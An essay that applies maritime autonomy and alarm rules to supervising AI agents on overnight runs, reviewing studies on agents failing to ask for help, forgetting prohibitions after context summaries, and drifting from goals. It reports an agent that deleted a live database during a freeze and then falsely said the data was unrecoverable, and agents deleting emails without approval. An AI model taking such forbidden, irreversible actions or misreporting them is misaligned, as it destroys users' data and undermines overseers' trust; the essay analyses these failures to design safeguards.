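The first premise is doubtful even for ships. Rødseth (2018) points out that if designers train a function by deep learning, nobody can define the limits of its abilities in advance. The paper suggests imposing limits from outside, for example on the number and distance of other ships. AI agents get nearly all their abilities from deep learning, so the problem is worse for them. They could still satisfy the premise if they reliably noticed, during the work, that they needed help.

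In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 tasks, half software engineering and half database queries. Annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all. Some were missing facts, such as a query about "quick" pit stops that didn't define quick. Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that released the missing information only if a question addressed a blocker. The researchers kept a task only if reference models nearly always failed it without asking questions.

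The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask. "Resolved" is the share of blockers it asked a useful question about.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: resolved | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
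| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Even in the best result, Claude's on database queries, about four in ten blockers went unresolved. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without noticing that anything was missing. Claude noticed missing information more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed under "alignment", Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

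An agent on an overnight run can't rely on asking all its questions before the supervisor goes to sleep, because most obstacles appear only once the work is under way. In a related test, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the description of each database task and let it ask questions, but gave it no access to the database. It resolved 11% of the blockers, down from 61% with access.

HiL-Bench is harsher than ordinary work because every task contains obstacles that an agent can't get past by guessing. The four models are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may ask better questions. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, it asked better questions and completed more of the tasks they had held back from training. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a final reward for the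 share of obstacles it found. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

But T_DL is a worst case. If an agent recognises its limits 95% of the time, the supervisor still has no deadline to rely on for the other 5%, and can't tell beforehand which cases those will be.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) takes another approach, using a separate learned rule instead of the agent's own judgment to determine when the agent should seek support from a person or a tool. In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the rule kept the rate of missed requests under control and substantially reduced unnecessary ones. A preset error rate is closer to what a ship designer would want, but a supervisor can't tell from it how many minutes are left.

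*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models mathematically how an agent that lacks a piece of information should choose between searching the records for it, continuing with work that doesn't depend on it, and asking a human. Once the independent work is finished, whether the agent should search again or ask depends on how the number of failed searches compares with two thresholds. This resembles Fjørtoft and Rødseth's fixed time to try before calling someone. The paper also finds that having more independent work can make it best to ask sooner, presumably because the agent then has something to do while it waits. On this view, an agent that gets stuck at two in the morning should send its question and continue with the rest of its work. However, the model assumes the agent knows something is missing, and the agents in HiL-Bench often didn't.

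### Response times and alerts away from the sea

The second premise holds better for ships than for agents. A remote operations centre with staff on duty around the clock can promise a maximum response time and test whether its staff meet it. One person running an agent from home can't promise much, because they may be ill or on a plane, and then T_MR has no upper bound. In that case, only work that stays safe indefinitely satisfies the rule.

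T_MR for an agent's supervisor can also grow during the run. A captain arriving on the bridge has to understand the current traffic, which takes about as long after six hours' sleep as after two. An agent's supervisor may have to understand everything the agent did in the meantime, because an error from the first hour can affect all the later work, and a faster agent will have done more work to review.

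As for the third premise, Porathe expects some requests from a ship to go unanswered during outages, so the automation must always have a solution of its own. An agent's message can get through and still go unseen because a phone is silenced or a chat channel is busy. A crash can also stop the program that would have sent the message, as in B ZERO's blackout. And an agent that doesn't detect that it needs help won't ask for it, even over a good connection.

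An alert that arrives may also contain too little information. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch From an Autonomous Navigation System*, another B ZERO paper, points out that an officer called to an empty bridge has to get all the necessary information from the automation. Porathe sketches a screen for this moment that shows the kind of problem, what the automation proposes to do about it, and how much time remains before it acts. An agent's request for help could include the same information. "Shall I continue?" is not enough, particularly if the supervisor can't tell what happens without a reply.

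### One night with an agent

Suppose a supervisor sleeps for eight hours with the phone off and needs 20 minutes in the morning to catch up on what the agent has done. The agent could run into trouble just after the supervisor falls asleep, so T_MR is 8 hours 20 minutes.

The agent passes if it only edits code on its own branch, a separate copy that no customer uses. Nothing it writes there can do harm until somebody merges it into the product, so T_DL is longer than any night. The agent may guess wrong about what the supervisor wanted, as many agents did in HiL-Bench, and waste some computing time and perhaps a morning's work, but that isn't a safety problem.

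Suppose the same agent could also delete production records, the live data that the company runs on. A deletion takes seconds, so T_DL for that function would be seconds. The shortest deadline applies to the whole agent, so the agent would fail the test by more than eight hours. A more careful model would be less likely to make a wrong deletion, but the supervisor would have no more time to stop one.

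The company could instead put a 12-hour hold on deletions. A program outside the agent's control receives each request, notifies the supervisor and waits 12 hours before carrying it out. T_DL for deletions is now 12 hours, and

12 h − 8 h 20 min = 3 h 40 min

is the time left to veto a deletion, even if the agent requested it at the worst moment. In the meantime the agent can do other work.

That margin depends on the assumptions. If reading in took 10 minutes for each hour of unattended work, it would take 80 minutes and leave 2 hours 40 minutes for the veto. If 40 deletions were waiting in the morning, the original margin would allow five and a half minutes for each. The hold fails over a weekend. A supervisor who leaves at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday morning has a T_MR of 63 hours 20 minutes, but a deletion requested as they leave goes through at six on Saturday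 morning. The company has to make the hold long enough to cover the longest absence it expects, or require approval for every deletion.

Ships don't need such a hold, because they have time to respond while other vessels are still far away. Two ships heading straight towards each other, both at 18 knots, have a closing speed of 36 knots. If radar detects the other vessel at 12 nautical miles, there are 20 minutes to respond, less the time needed to turn. A longer radar range or a lower speed allows more time. Rødseth and colleagues note that most merchant ships move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre than cars, which makes it easier to rely on a human who needs time to understand the situation.

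The distance between two ships gives a supervisor time to act before they collide, but an agent can delete records with a single command, and no instrument could detect the mistake beforehand. Someone has to build in a delay between the agent's decision and the harm if there is to be any time to intervene.

A built-in deadline has one advantage over a ship's. It starts automatically with a certain type of action, so it works even if the agent doesn't know it is making a mistake. It therefore doesn't depend on the first premise, the one agents satisfy worst. The supervisor still has to receive the notice and read it in time. The hold also covers only the actions that somebody thought to delay, so an agent that has to wait 12 hours to delete a record could still overwrite it with wrong values in a second.

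## Limits on what may be done without supervision

It is usually safer to define what an agent may do alone than to try to list every dangerous action, because the list will miss some. Designers of autonomous ships also have to define what a ship may do alone, and the MASS Code provides terms for doing so.

### From the design domain to an unsafe state

An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system, such as a ship's cameras, can work as intended. These conditions include faults inside the system as well as weather and geography. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot do. It includes the design domains of the relevant systems and the division of work between people and automation, so the same ship may have a wider envelope when an operator is watching.

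Suppose a cargo ship sails along a coast with nobody on the bridge. Its cameras can identify other vessels only when visibility is at least two nautical miles, which is a limit of their design domain. The ship's envelope also allows for thicker fog, provided that it slows to six knots, its radar works and an operator ashore watches the radar picture.

Fog now cuts visibility to half a mile. The cameras are outside their design domain, so the ship enters a degraded state, in which it slows down, the operator starts watching and the voyage continues within the envelope. Then the radar fails. Sailing blind is outside the envelope, so the ship should enter a fallback state, such as a stop. If it carries on at six knots instead, it is in an unsafe state: it has left the envelope without entering a fallback state, and it may cause an accident unless somebody intervenes.

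The envelope should include every degraded state that designers can reasonably foresee, so they can't treat fog as unforeseen. However, the IMO does not always use the terms consistently. One passage of the Code describes a fallback state as continued operation at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth define the envelope more exactly, as a set of pairs (*s*, *e*), where *s* is a state of the ship and *e* is an event that can happen in that state. Designers assign each pair to the automation, to the operator, or to the automation with the operator in reserve. In the example, "radar fails in clear weather" can be inside the envelope because the cameras still work, while "radar fails in fog" is outside. Separate limits for radar and visibility would not show that the effect of a radar failure depends on the weather.

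The terms fit an agent fairly well. If an agent's web search breaks while it is repairing software, it may be able to continue in a degraded state, using saved documentation. If the automatic tests break too, it cannot check whether its repairs work, and it should stop. If it installs untested repairs in the live product anyway, it is in an unsafe state.

### When contact worsens, the envelope shrinks

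The Code treats coverage and connectivity as part of a ship's geographical limits, alongside traffic. A ship's documents may specify where it needs a link, how much bandwidth the link must have and how much delay is acceptable. These requirements can differ between phases of the voyage. If a ship may enter a busy strait only while an operator has live video, it must stay out once the link can carry only alarms, though it may still be free to sail in open water.

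For an agent, the supervisor's availability matters more than the quality of the connection. A supervisor who is away for hours will still answer within a known time, but an unreachable one may not, so an agent should have narrower permissions when its supervisor is unreachable.

The limits should also depend on the action. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. The table below sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and whom they affect.

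| Action | Supervisor present | Away for hours | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be undone; affects only the agent's workspace (editing a copy of the code) | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed to the end of the approved plan |
| Can be undone; affects colleagues (editing a shared document that keeps old versions) | Proceed and report | Proceed if the plan includes it | Prepare the change and wait |
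| Can be undone; affects outsiders (changing a price on the website) | Ask first | Ask and wait | Prepare the change and wait |
| Cannot be undone; affects only the project (spending on computing) | Proceed up to a limit | Proceed up to the same limit | Proceed up to a lower limit |
| Cannot be undone; affects colleagues (deleting live records) | Ask first | Request it, with a hold long enough for a veto | Blocked |
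| Cannot be undone; affects outsiders (emailing a customer) | Ask first | Draft only | Draft only |

Deletions are blocked in the last column because a hold could run out before an unreachable supervisor sees the request.

Some actions can be undone only in part or under certain conditions. The company can correct a wrong price in a minute, but a customer may already have paid it. Deleted records can be recovered if there is a backup and somebody has checked that it works. People should therefore decide in advance which row an action belongs to, rather than leave that decision to an unsupervised agent.

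### An approved plan with room to deviate

The Code's rule for voyage plans is stricter than most people's arrangements with their AI agents. The navigation system should not be able to use a plan, even one it drew up itself, or any change to a plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. During the voyage, the system should keep comparing the ship's progress with the plan, stay within predefined limits of deviation, and alert the master if circumstances require a departure from the plan.

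Limits of deviation exist because a ship that meets a fishing boat can't wait for somebody ashore to approve a turn. Fjørtoft and Rødseth distinguish "autonomous execution", in which the ship follows the plan as given, from "autonomous control", in which it departs from the plan within margins that the operator has allowed. A ship might be free to leave its track by half a mile to pass the fishing boat, but need approval to take a different strait. The Code calls for an alert when the ship has to deviate and for approval when the plan changes, but it leaves the people who set the limits to decide where a deviation becomes a change of plan.

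An agent could work under the same rule. Suppose its job is to replace an outdated payment library, a package of ready-made code, in a company's software. It writes a plan and the supervisor approves it with these margins:

- The agent may change files in the payment folder and its tests, and nothing else.
- It may spend up to $40 on computing.
- It may reorder the steps and fix bugs that block them.
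- After three failed attempts at the same step, it must report the problem and move on to work that doesn't depend on it.
- It needs a new approval to add another outside package or change how the database stores payments.

The approved plan should be stored where the agent can read it but not edit it, or the agent could change the plan to match what it has done. A separate program can then compare the plan with the files changed and the money spent. Checking whether new payment code, for example, does what the supervisor wanted would be much harder for that program.

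### Can an agent tell when it has left its envelope?

Under the Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, and operators should get an alert when a critical system is about to leave it. Many of a ship's limits can be expressed as numbers, so sensors can check them. The Code's examples include wind speed, wave height, water depth and the number of ships within six nautical miles.

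An agent's limits are mostly written in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. For example, "Don't contact customers about the outage" leaves open whether an automatic receipt counts. The agent's task is also open-ended, so nobody can list all the pairs of states and events beforehand. The comparison with ships is weakest here. An agent can also lose track of a limit partway through its run, a problem ships hardly have.

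A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. On a long run, the instructions, tool results and notes eventually approach that limit. The surrounding software then usually has the model summarize the text, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The model loses any instruction that was only in the discarded text unless the summary repeats it.

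Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries omit the rules an agent was given. In one test, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. They had to write their own implementation, without copying the original or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though each summary request explicitly asked the model to keep constraints.

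GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's left out an average of 0.51. For the models with large context windows, Salle and colleagues triggered compaction earlier than usual, so an ordinary run of the same length would probably involve fewer summaries.

They also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind by rereading its own files, but a prohibition leaves no trace in the work. Losing a prohibition may not hurt the result either, since benchmark scores for two of the models barely changed with the frequency of compaction. A supervisor who judges a run by its output could therefore miss the loss.

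A rule's absence from the summary doesn't prove that the agent will break it. In these experiments, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so compaction can't have been the cause. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that compaction has an effect. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until instructed. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 of them.

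The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The experiment used a single open model, gpt-oss-120b, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger models.

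Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks and found a similar pattern. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, they broke rules in 30% of cases on average. Rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. GLM-5.1 did well mainly because of its summaries. In a smaller test on five company-specific rules, it broke the rule 7% of the time when working from its own summary and 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's.

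After compaction, violations rose most for a company's own rules. Violations of rules such as "no purchases above $100" rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. This is a problem for supervisors because an agent's envelope consists largely of local rules. The summaries in the main test were very short, though. When Chen raised the word limit from 15 to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

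Newer models still lose information when their work is summarised. *CompAct-Bench* (November 2026) took long tasks that agents had completed successfully, summarised the work partway through and had models finish from the summary. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%.

### Drift and sudden breakdown

An agent can also leave its envelope by gradually drifting from its goal, even when all its instructions are still in its context. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent it evaluated drifted to some degree in runs of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

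*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to cut emissions instead. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. For a fully invested portfolio, it is the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near zero.

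Many models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Some continued in the wrong direction, and others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Restarting a troubled run with a better model may therefore not be enough if that model also receives the old one's history. The experiment used ten simulated runs per condition, models from 2025 or earlier, and deliberate pressure, so its results don't show how often drift occurs in ordinary work.

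Breakdowns can also be abrupt. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, and even the best model had runs that collapsed. Typically, the agent misunderstood something small, such as whether an order had arrived, and then went off on a tangent or gave up. The collapses didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so better summaries alone wouldn't have prevented them.

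An instrument for detecting such a breakdown would be the nearest thing an agent has to a wind gauge. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose one that measures how disorderly an agent's recent use of tools has been:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the last five tool calls that went to tool *i*. The method reports a "meltdown" when *H* is above a threshold and has risen sharply. Across 396 tasks and ten open models, the highest meltdown rate was 19%, and the most capable models had the highest rates. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies. Some of the pattern could be an artefact of the measure, because an ambitious strategy may well use more kinds of tools.

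The formula also misses some failures. Five calls to five different tools give the maximum, *H* = log 5, or about 1.61, while five calls to the same tool give zero. An agent stuck repeating one call would therefore appear orderly, although Khanal and colleagues count loops as a form of meltdown. The measure would also miss an agent that pursues the wrong goal without behaving erratically.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

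An agent may not need to notice its limits if something else enforces them. Permissions can stop it from deleting records, and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, can cut it off from everything outside the project. One of the best-known cases from 2025 supports this view.

In July of that year, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from users' descriptions and hosts it. Lemkin reported on social media that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies, during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically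 separate development databases from live ones.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. It may have lost track of the freeze or disregarded it. The separation Masad announced helps either way, because the agent no longer works on the live data. The false report about the backup is another reason not to let an agent judge whether its own actions can be undone.

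Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the two conditions separately in 1,800 simulated runs with five models. The agents did ordinary office and technical work and always had a permitted way to finish it. In the main experiment, they took the forbidden action in 55% of runs when it was possible and their instructions lacked the relevant prohibition. They never took it when the prohibition was restored. In a further comparison, agents violated the prohibitions in 87% of runs when summaries omitted them and in none when summaries kept them.

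There were also no violations when the forbidden action was unavailable, but this was inevitable because Ying and colleagues counted only unauthorised actions that took effect. The result illustrates why permissions work but tells us little about agents. The researchers removed the prohibitions on purpose, so the 55% and 87% figures show what can happen when a rule is lost, not how often rules are lost.

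An easier measure is to keep the rules separate from the conversation and reinsert them after every summary. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues used a program that collects a user's constraints during the session, and more than 90% of the constraints survived. But the 13 sessions with deletions after a repeated instruction suggest that the agent will sometimes disobey rules it has read. For an action as serious as deleting live records, a permission is the better safeguard.

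Permissions could enforce many of the local rules that summaries omit. A payment system can refuse purchases above $100, and a mail server can block messages to addresses outside the company. The three rules in the programming test by Salle and colleagues are harder to enforce. A sandbox can cut off the internet, and a program can search for copied files, but deciding whether an implementation is original takes judgement.

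Outside limits are also of little use when the harm comes from actions the agent must be allowed to take. An agent that may write to customers can send them wrong information. The trading agents in Menon and colleagues' experiment had to be free to buy and sell stocks, and those that drifted did so by making trades that any permission system would have allowed. Somebody would have had to compare the portfolio with the original instruction to find the problem.

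## When to check in

A supervisor who can't watch a whole run has to decide when to look at it. A check-in is a contact between agent and supervisor, and it can happen at a set time, after an event, or when the agent proposes an action. Most working arrangements combine these triggers because each can miss problems on its own.

### Clock, event or proposed action

A clock-triggered check-in happens at fixed times, whether or not anything seems wrong. It can reveal problems that nobody has noticed, such as an agent that has drifted from its goal. But it takes up people's attention even when all is well, and an error made just after one check-in stays hidden until the next.

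An event-triggered check-in starts when, for example, an engine overheats, a test fails or an agent finds a contradiction in its instructions. It takes almost no human time while the work goes well, and it comes soon after the event. But someone has to anticipate the event, and an instrument or the agent itself has to detect it. HiL-Bench showed with planted obstacles that agents are unreliable at this, and a lack of alerts can also mean that the alarm is broken.

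When a proposed action triggers the check-in, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for an answer. This can prevent harm, whereas the other two kinds of check-in mostly find it afterwards. It misses harm that builds up from steps nobody thought needed approval, like the trades of the simulated portfolio managers that drifted. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a person who has approved sixty harmless requests may not read the next one. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that routine approval of every output is not oversight at all.

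### The watch alarm on the bridge

Conventional ships have long had a clock-triggered check, but it checks the officer on watch and not the machine. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) describe an alarm that detects when the officer has fallen ill, fallen asleep or otherwise stopped responding. It works as follows:

1. The alarm stays dormant for a period that the master sets, between 3 and 12 minutes.
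2. At the end of that period, a light flashes on the bridge.
3. If nobody resets the alarm within 15 seconds, it sounds on the bridge.
4. After another 15 seconds, it sounds where the master or a backup officer is, loudly enough to wake a sleeper.
5. After another 90 seconds, it sounds where other crew members who could help are. Larger ships can extend this last delay to 3 minutes, so that the master or backup officer has time to reach the bridge.

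The officer can stop the sequence at any stage with a single action, which starts a new dormant period. Cargo ships may combine the last two stages and wake everyone at once.

If an officer collapses just after resetting a 12-minute alarm, the master hears about it 12½ minutes later, when a ship at 18 knots has travelled 3.75 nautical miles. With a 3-minute alarm, the ship would travel about one nautical mile, but the officer would have to respond up to 20 times an hour instead of 5.

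The standards try to stop people from cheating. The officer can reset the alarm only from parts of the bridge with a proper lookout, and holding the button down doesn't extend the period. Only the master can change the settings. Other equipment may reset the alarm if it can register the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness". A button press is much better evidence of activity than of alertness, and clicking "approve" on an agent's request has the same weakness. A reply that requires some knowledge of the work, such as a choice between two described options, is better evidence that the supervisor is following it.

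The standards also describe an automatic mode, in which the alarm works only while the autopilot is on. The IMO later advised crews not to use this mode, and Lloyd's Register explains that a ship can't use it and still comply with the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The convention requires the alarm to be on whenever the ship is under way at sea. The alarm is needed during hand steering too, because the officer at the helm can still fall ill.

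### Engine rooms with nobody in them

On many cargo ships, the engineers sleep while the engine runs. Since 1984, SOLAS has had detailed rules for these "periodically unattended machinery spaces", and the rules rely mainly on events:

1. A sensor detects a fault. An alarm sounds in the engine control room, and a display shows what kind of fault it is.
2. The alarm also sounds in the engineers' common rooms and, through a selector switch, in at least one engineer's cabin. The bridge gets an alarm if the officer on watch needs to know or act.
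3. If nobody attends to the fault within a limited time, the system sets off the general engineers' alarm. The British rules in *Part VIII Boilers and Machinery* (2004) require this alarm to be clearly audible in the engineers' accommodation.
4. If a serious fault creates immediate danger, a safety system shuts down the affected part of the plant without waiting for anyone. It stops the ship's propulsion only in extreme cases.

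SOLAS doesn't define "limited time", whereas the bridge standards specify every delay to the second. Riviera reports that in January 2026, Alasdair Wishart of the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology asked the IMO for dedicated performance standards for engine-room alarms.

An agent's alarm is often one notification to one phone. Under the engine-room rules, an unanswered alarm goes to more people. An agent's unanswered alarm could go to a colleague who has agreed to be woken and has the authority to pause the run.

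Large ship engines start on compressed air, and each failed attempt uses some of it. New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* therefore limit the number of automatic attempts in a row and require a low-pressure alarm to sound while there is still enough air to start the engine. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step uses up its budget in the same way. Its low-budget alarm should sound before the money runs out, because the agent may need some to finish its current step and report what it has done.

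Someone also has to make sure the alarm works. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) called for a fire alarm that reaches both the bridge and a responsible engineer. The alarm should switch to emergency power if the main supply fails, a protection B ZERO's officer alarm needed in the simulated blackouts. After installation, the crew or the yard should test it realistically with simulated smoke. A supervisor can run an equivalent test by having the agent's software raise a harmless alarm at three in the morning to check whether the phone rings and anyone wakes up.

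An engineer who goes alone to the machinery spaces to deal with a fault also needs to be checked on. IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* includes a "personnel alarm" to confirm that an engineer on duty alone there is safe.

### Gliders that surface to call home

An underwater glider is a small unmanned vehicle that collects ocean data for weeks at a time. It sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn some of that movement into forward motion. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so operators can reach it by radio or satellite only when it surfaces. Of the three maritime examples, it is the closest to an agent on an overnight run, because long periods without contact are planned.

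Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010) includes a sample mission in which both events and elapsed time make the glider surface. It surfaces at every waypoint, when its scientific computer signals it to, and when it has had no communication for 20 minutes. At the surface it takes a GPS position, reports, and waits up to five minutes for the pilot to interrupt. If nobody does, it resumes the mission. According to SWFSC's *Slocum Glider Pilot Reference*, the options for a pilot who answers include sending the glider straight back down, ending the mission, keeping it up for another five minutes, and having it call again in half an hour.

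These rules are still in use. In a glider's log from 15 October 2025, the reason listed for surfacing 27 hours into the mission is "no comms for a while" (Rutgers, 2025).

Two emergency timers back up the ordinary check-ins. In the sample mission, the software aborts and brings the glider to the surface if nothing resets its watchdog, a countdown timer, for 7,000 seconds (just under two hours). The second timer is in hardware and doesn't depend on the software. If it runs out, it switches on a satellite transmitter, pumps air into a bladder and releases a weight so that the glider floats. The manual gives the hardware timer's length as 18 hours in one passage and as either 2 or 16 hours in another. Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) sets the software abort at 48,600 seconds (13½ hours). Each software value is a little shorter than one of the hardware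 settings, presumably so that the gentler abort comes first.

Either a GPS position or a keystroke resets the glider's watchdog timer, so the glider doesn't abort just because its operators have gone silent. The timer detects a glider that has failed to surface, but one that surfaces regularly could run for weeks unsupervised. An agent has the same problem if any sign of activity resets its timer. A program that only checks whether the agent is still running doesn't show whether the supervisor has looked at the work.

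Operators of the Seaglider, a similar vehicle, must decide beforehand what should happen when contact fails. The University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's *Parameter Reference Manual* (2021) gives example settings under which a dive takes 5½ hours and the glider calls in after each one, trying up to five times with a minute between calls. After one dive without contact, it can increase its buoyancy to raise its antenna. After ten, it can try to hold its position and spend longer at the surface. If a single dive lasts more than 24 hours, the glider stays at the surface and calls about every ten minutes.

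Once it has stopped in this way, it goes back to work only when the pilot sends a "resume" command, which is separate from the ordinary "go" command. A similar distinction might have helped the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the agent sometimes took a message such as "continue" as permission to delete emails.

### How often to check

Constant checking leaves a supervisor no time for other work, but if checks are rare, a day's work may be ruined before the supervisor notices. With a few assumptions, the supervisor can calculate the best interval between checks.

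Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of times per hour that the agent goes wrong, and *k* the loss for each hour that an error goes unnoticed. The supervisor checks every *t* hours, so the checks cost *c*/*t* per hour. An error is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, *t*/2. Errors therefore cost *k*·*r*·*t*/2 per hour, and the total is

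cost per hour = *c*/*t* + *k*·*r*·*t*/2

Longer intervals make the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*c*/*t*² + *k*·*r*/2 = 0, and

*t* = √(2*c* / (*k*·*r*))

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes of attention, the agent goes wrong once in 40 hours, and each hour the error goes unnoticed adds 30 minutes of repair work. Then *t* = √(2 × 10 / (30 × 1/40)) = √26.7, or about 5.2 hours.

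| Hours between checks | Checking, minutes per hour | Repairs, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

The total changes little near the best interval. Sleeping for eight hours without a check makes it only about 10% higher than waking for one after five hours, and that doesn't count the sleep lost by waking. A rough estimate of the failure rate is also enough. If the true rate is twice the estimate, the interval is too long by a factor of 1.4, but the total is only 6% above the minimum.

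Barlow, Hunter and Proschan solved a more general version in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963), which asks when to inspect a system whose failure only an inspection can reveal. For a constant failure rate, their exact condition is

*e*^(*rt*) − *rt* = 1 + *rc*/*k*

In the example, this gives 5.1 hours, so the square root is close enough. Their method also covers systems that become more likely to fail the longer they run, which should be checked more often as time goes on. Agents on long runs may be such systems. In the experiments of Salle and colleagues, an agent's summaries lost more of its rules as the run went on, so a supervisor might check after five hours, then after another four, then after another three.

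Two of the assumptions are doubtful for agents. Checks take longer when there is more to read, so *c* isn't constant. If the reading grows in proportion to the time since the last check, the supervisor spends the same total time reading however often they check, so the reading doesn't affect the best *t*. Only the fixed part of a check matters, such as opening the project and remembering what it was about. If 5 of the 10 minutes are fixed and the rest is reading of this kind, the best interval falls to 3.7 hours.

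The formula also assumes that a check finds every error. If a check finds an existing error only with probability *p*, some errors survive one or more checks, and the average time before discovery rises from *t*/2 to *t*(1/*p* − 1/2). If the supervisor catches half of the errors at each check, the best interval in the original example is about 3 hours. This estimate is still optimistic, because a supervisor who misses a mistake once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

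### When a later check is useless

The formula relies on the loss growing with time, so that finding an error sooner saves something. This isn't true of an action that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the whole loss, *L*, occurs in the first second. The cost per hour becomes

*c*/*t* + *r*·*L*

The second part no longer depends on *t*, so under the formula, the supervisor should never check, because a check takes ten minutes and can't bring the data back. Later checks are useless here, but the supervisor can still refuse the action before it happens.

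Whether to require approval is a separate calculation. If the proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer would catch the mistake with probability *q*, approval is worth having when

*p*·*q*·*L* > *c* + the cost of waiting

Suppose the lost database would take 200 hours to rebuild, a careful review takes 10 minutes and always catches the mistake, and waiting does no harm. Asking for approval then saves time on average if more than one deletion in 1,200 would be wrong. If the reviewer catches only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to one in 120. A tired person who approves everything has a *q* of nearly zero, so even a very large loss wouldn't justify asking.

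For some actions, such as posting a wrong price on a website, a later check can limit the loss but not undo all of it. A company can also give itself more time with a hold, like the 12-hour delay on deletions described earlier, as long as somebody checks before the hold ends.

### Permission that lapses

If the supervisor misses a scheduled check-in, perhaps by falling asleep beforehand, the agent carries on working. A lease gives the agent permission to work until a set time, and the work stops then unless somebody renews it.

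The idea comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which proposed it for systems in which many computers keep local copies of files from a central server. Before changing a file, the server needs approval from every computer that holds a copy, or some will keep using the old version. But a crashed computer can't reply, so the server could wait forever. A lease lets each computer rely on its copy only for a limited time. If a computer doesn't reply, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change. Shorter leases reduce that wait but require more renewals, a tradeoff similar to the one in choosing a checking interval.

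A supervisor might grant an agent two leases at six in the evening. One lets the agent edit its own copy of the code until nine the next morning, and the other lets it spend money on computing until midnight. After midnight, the payment system blocks further purchases, so nobody has to be awake to send a stop order.

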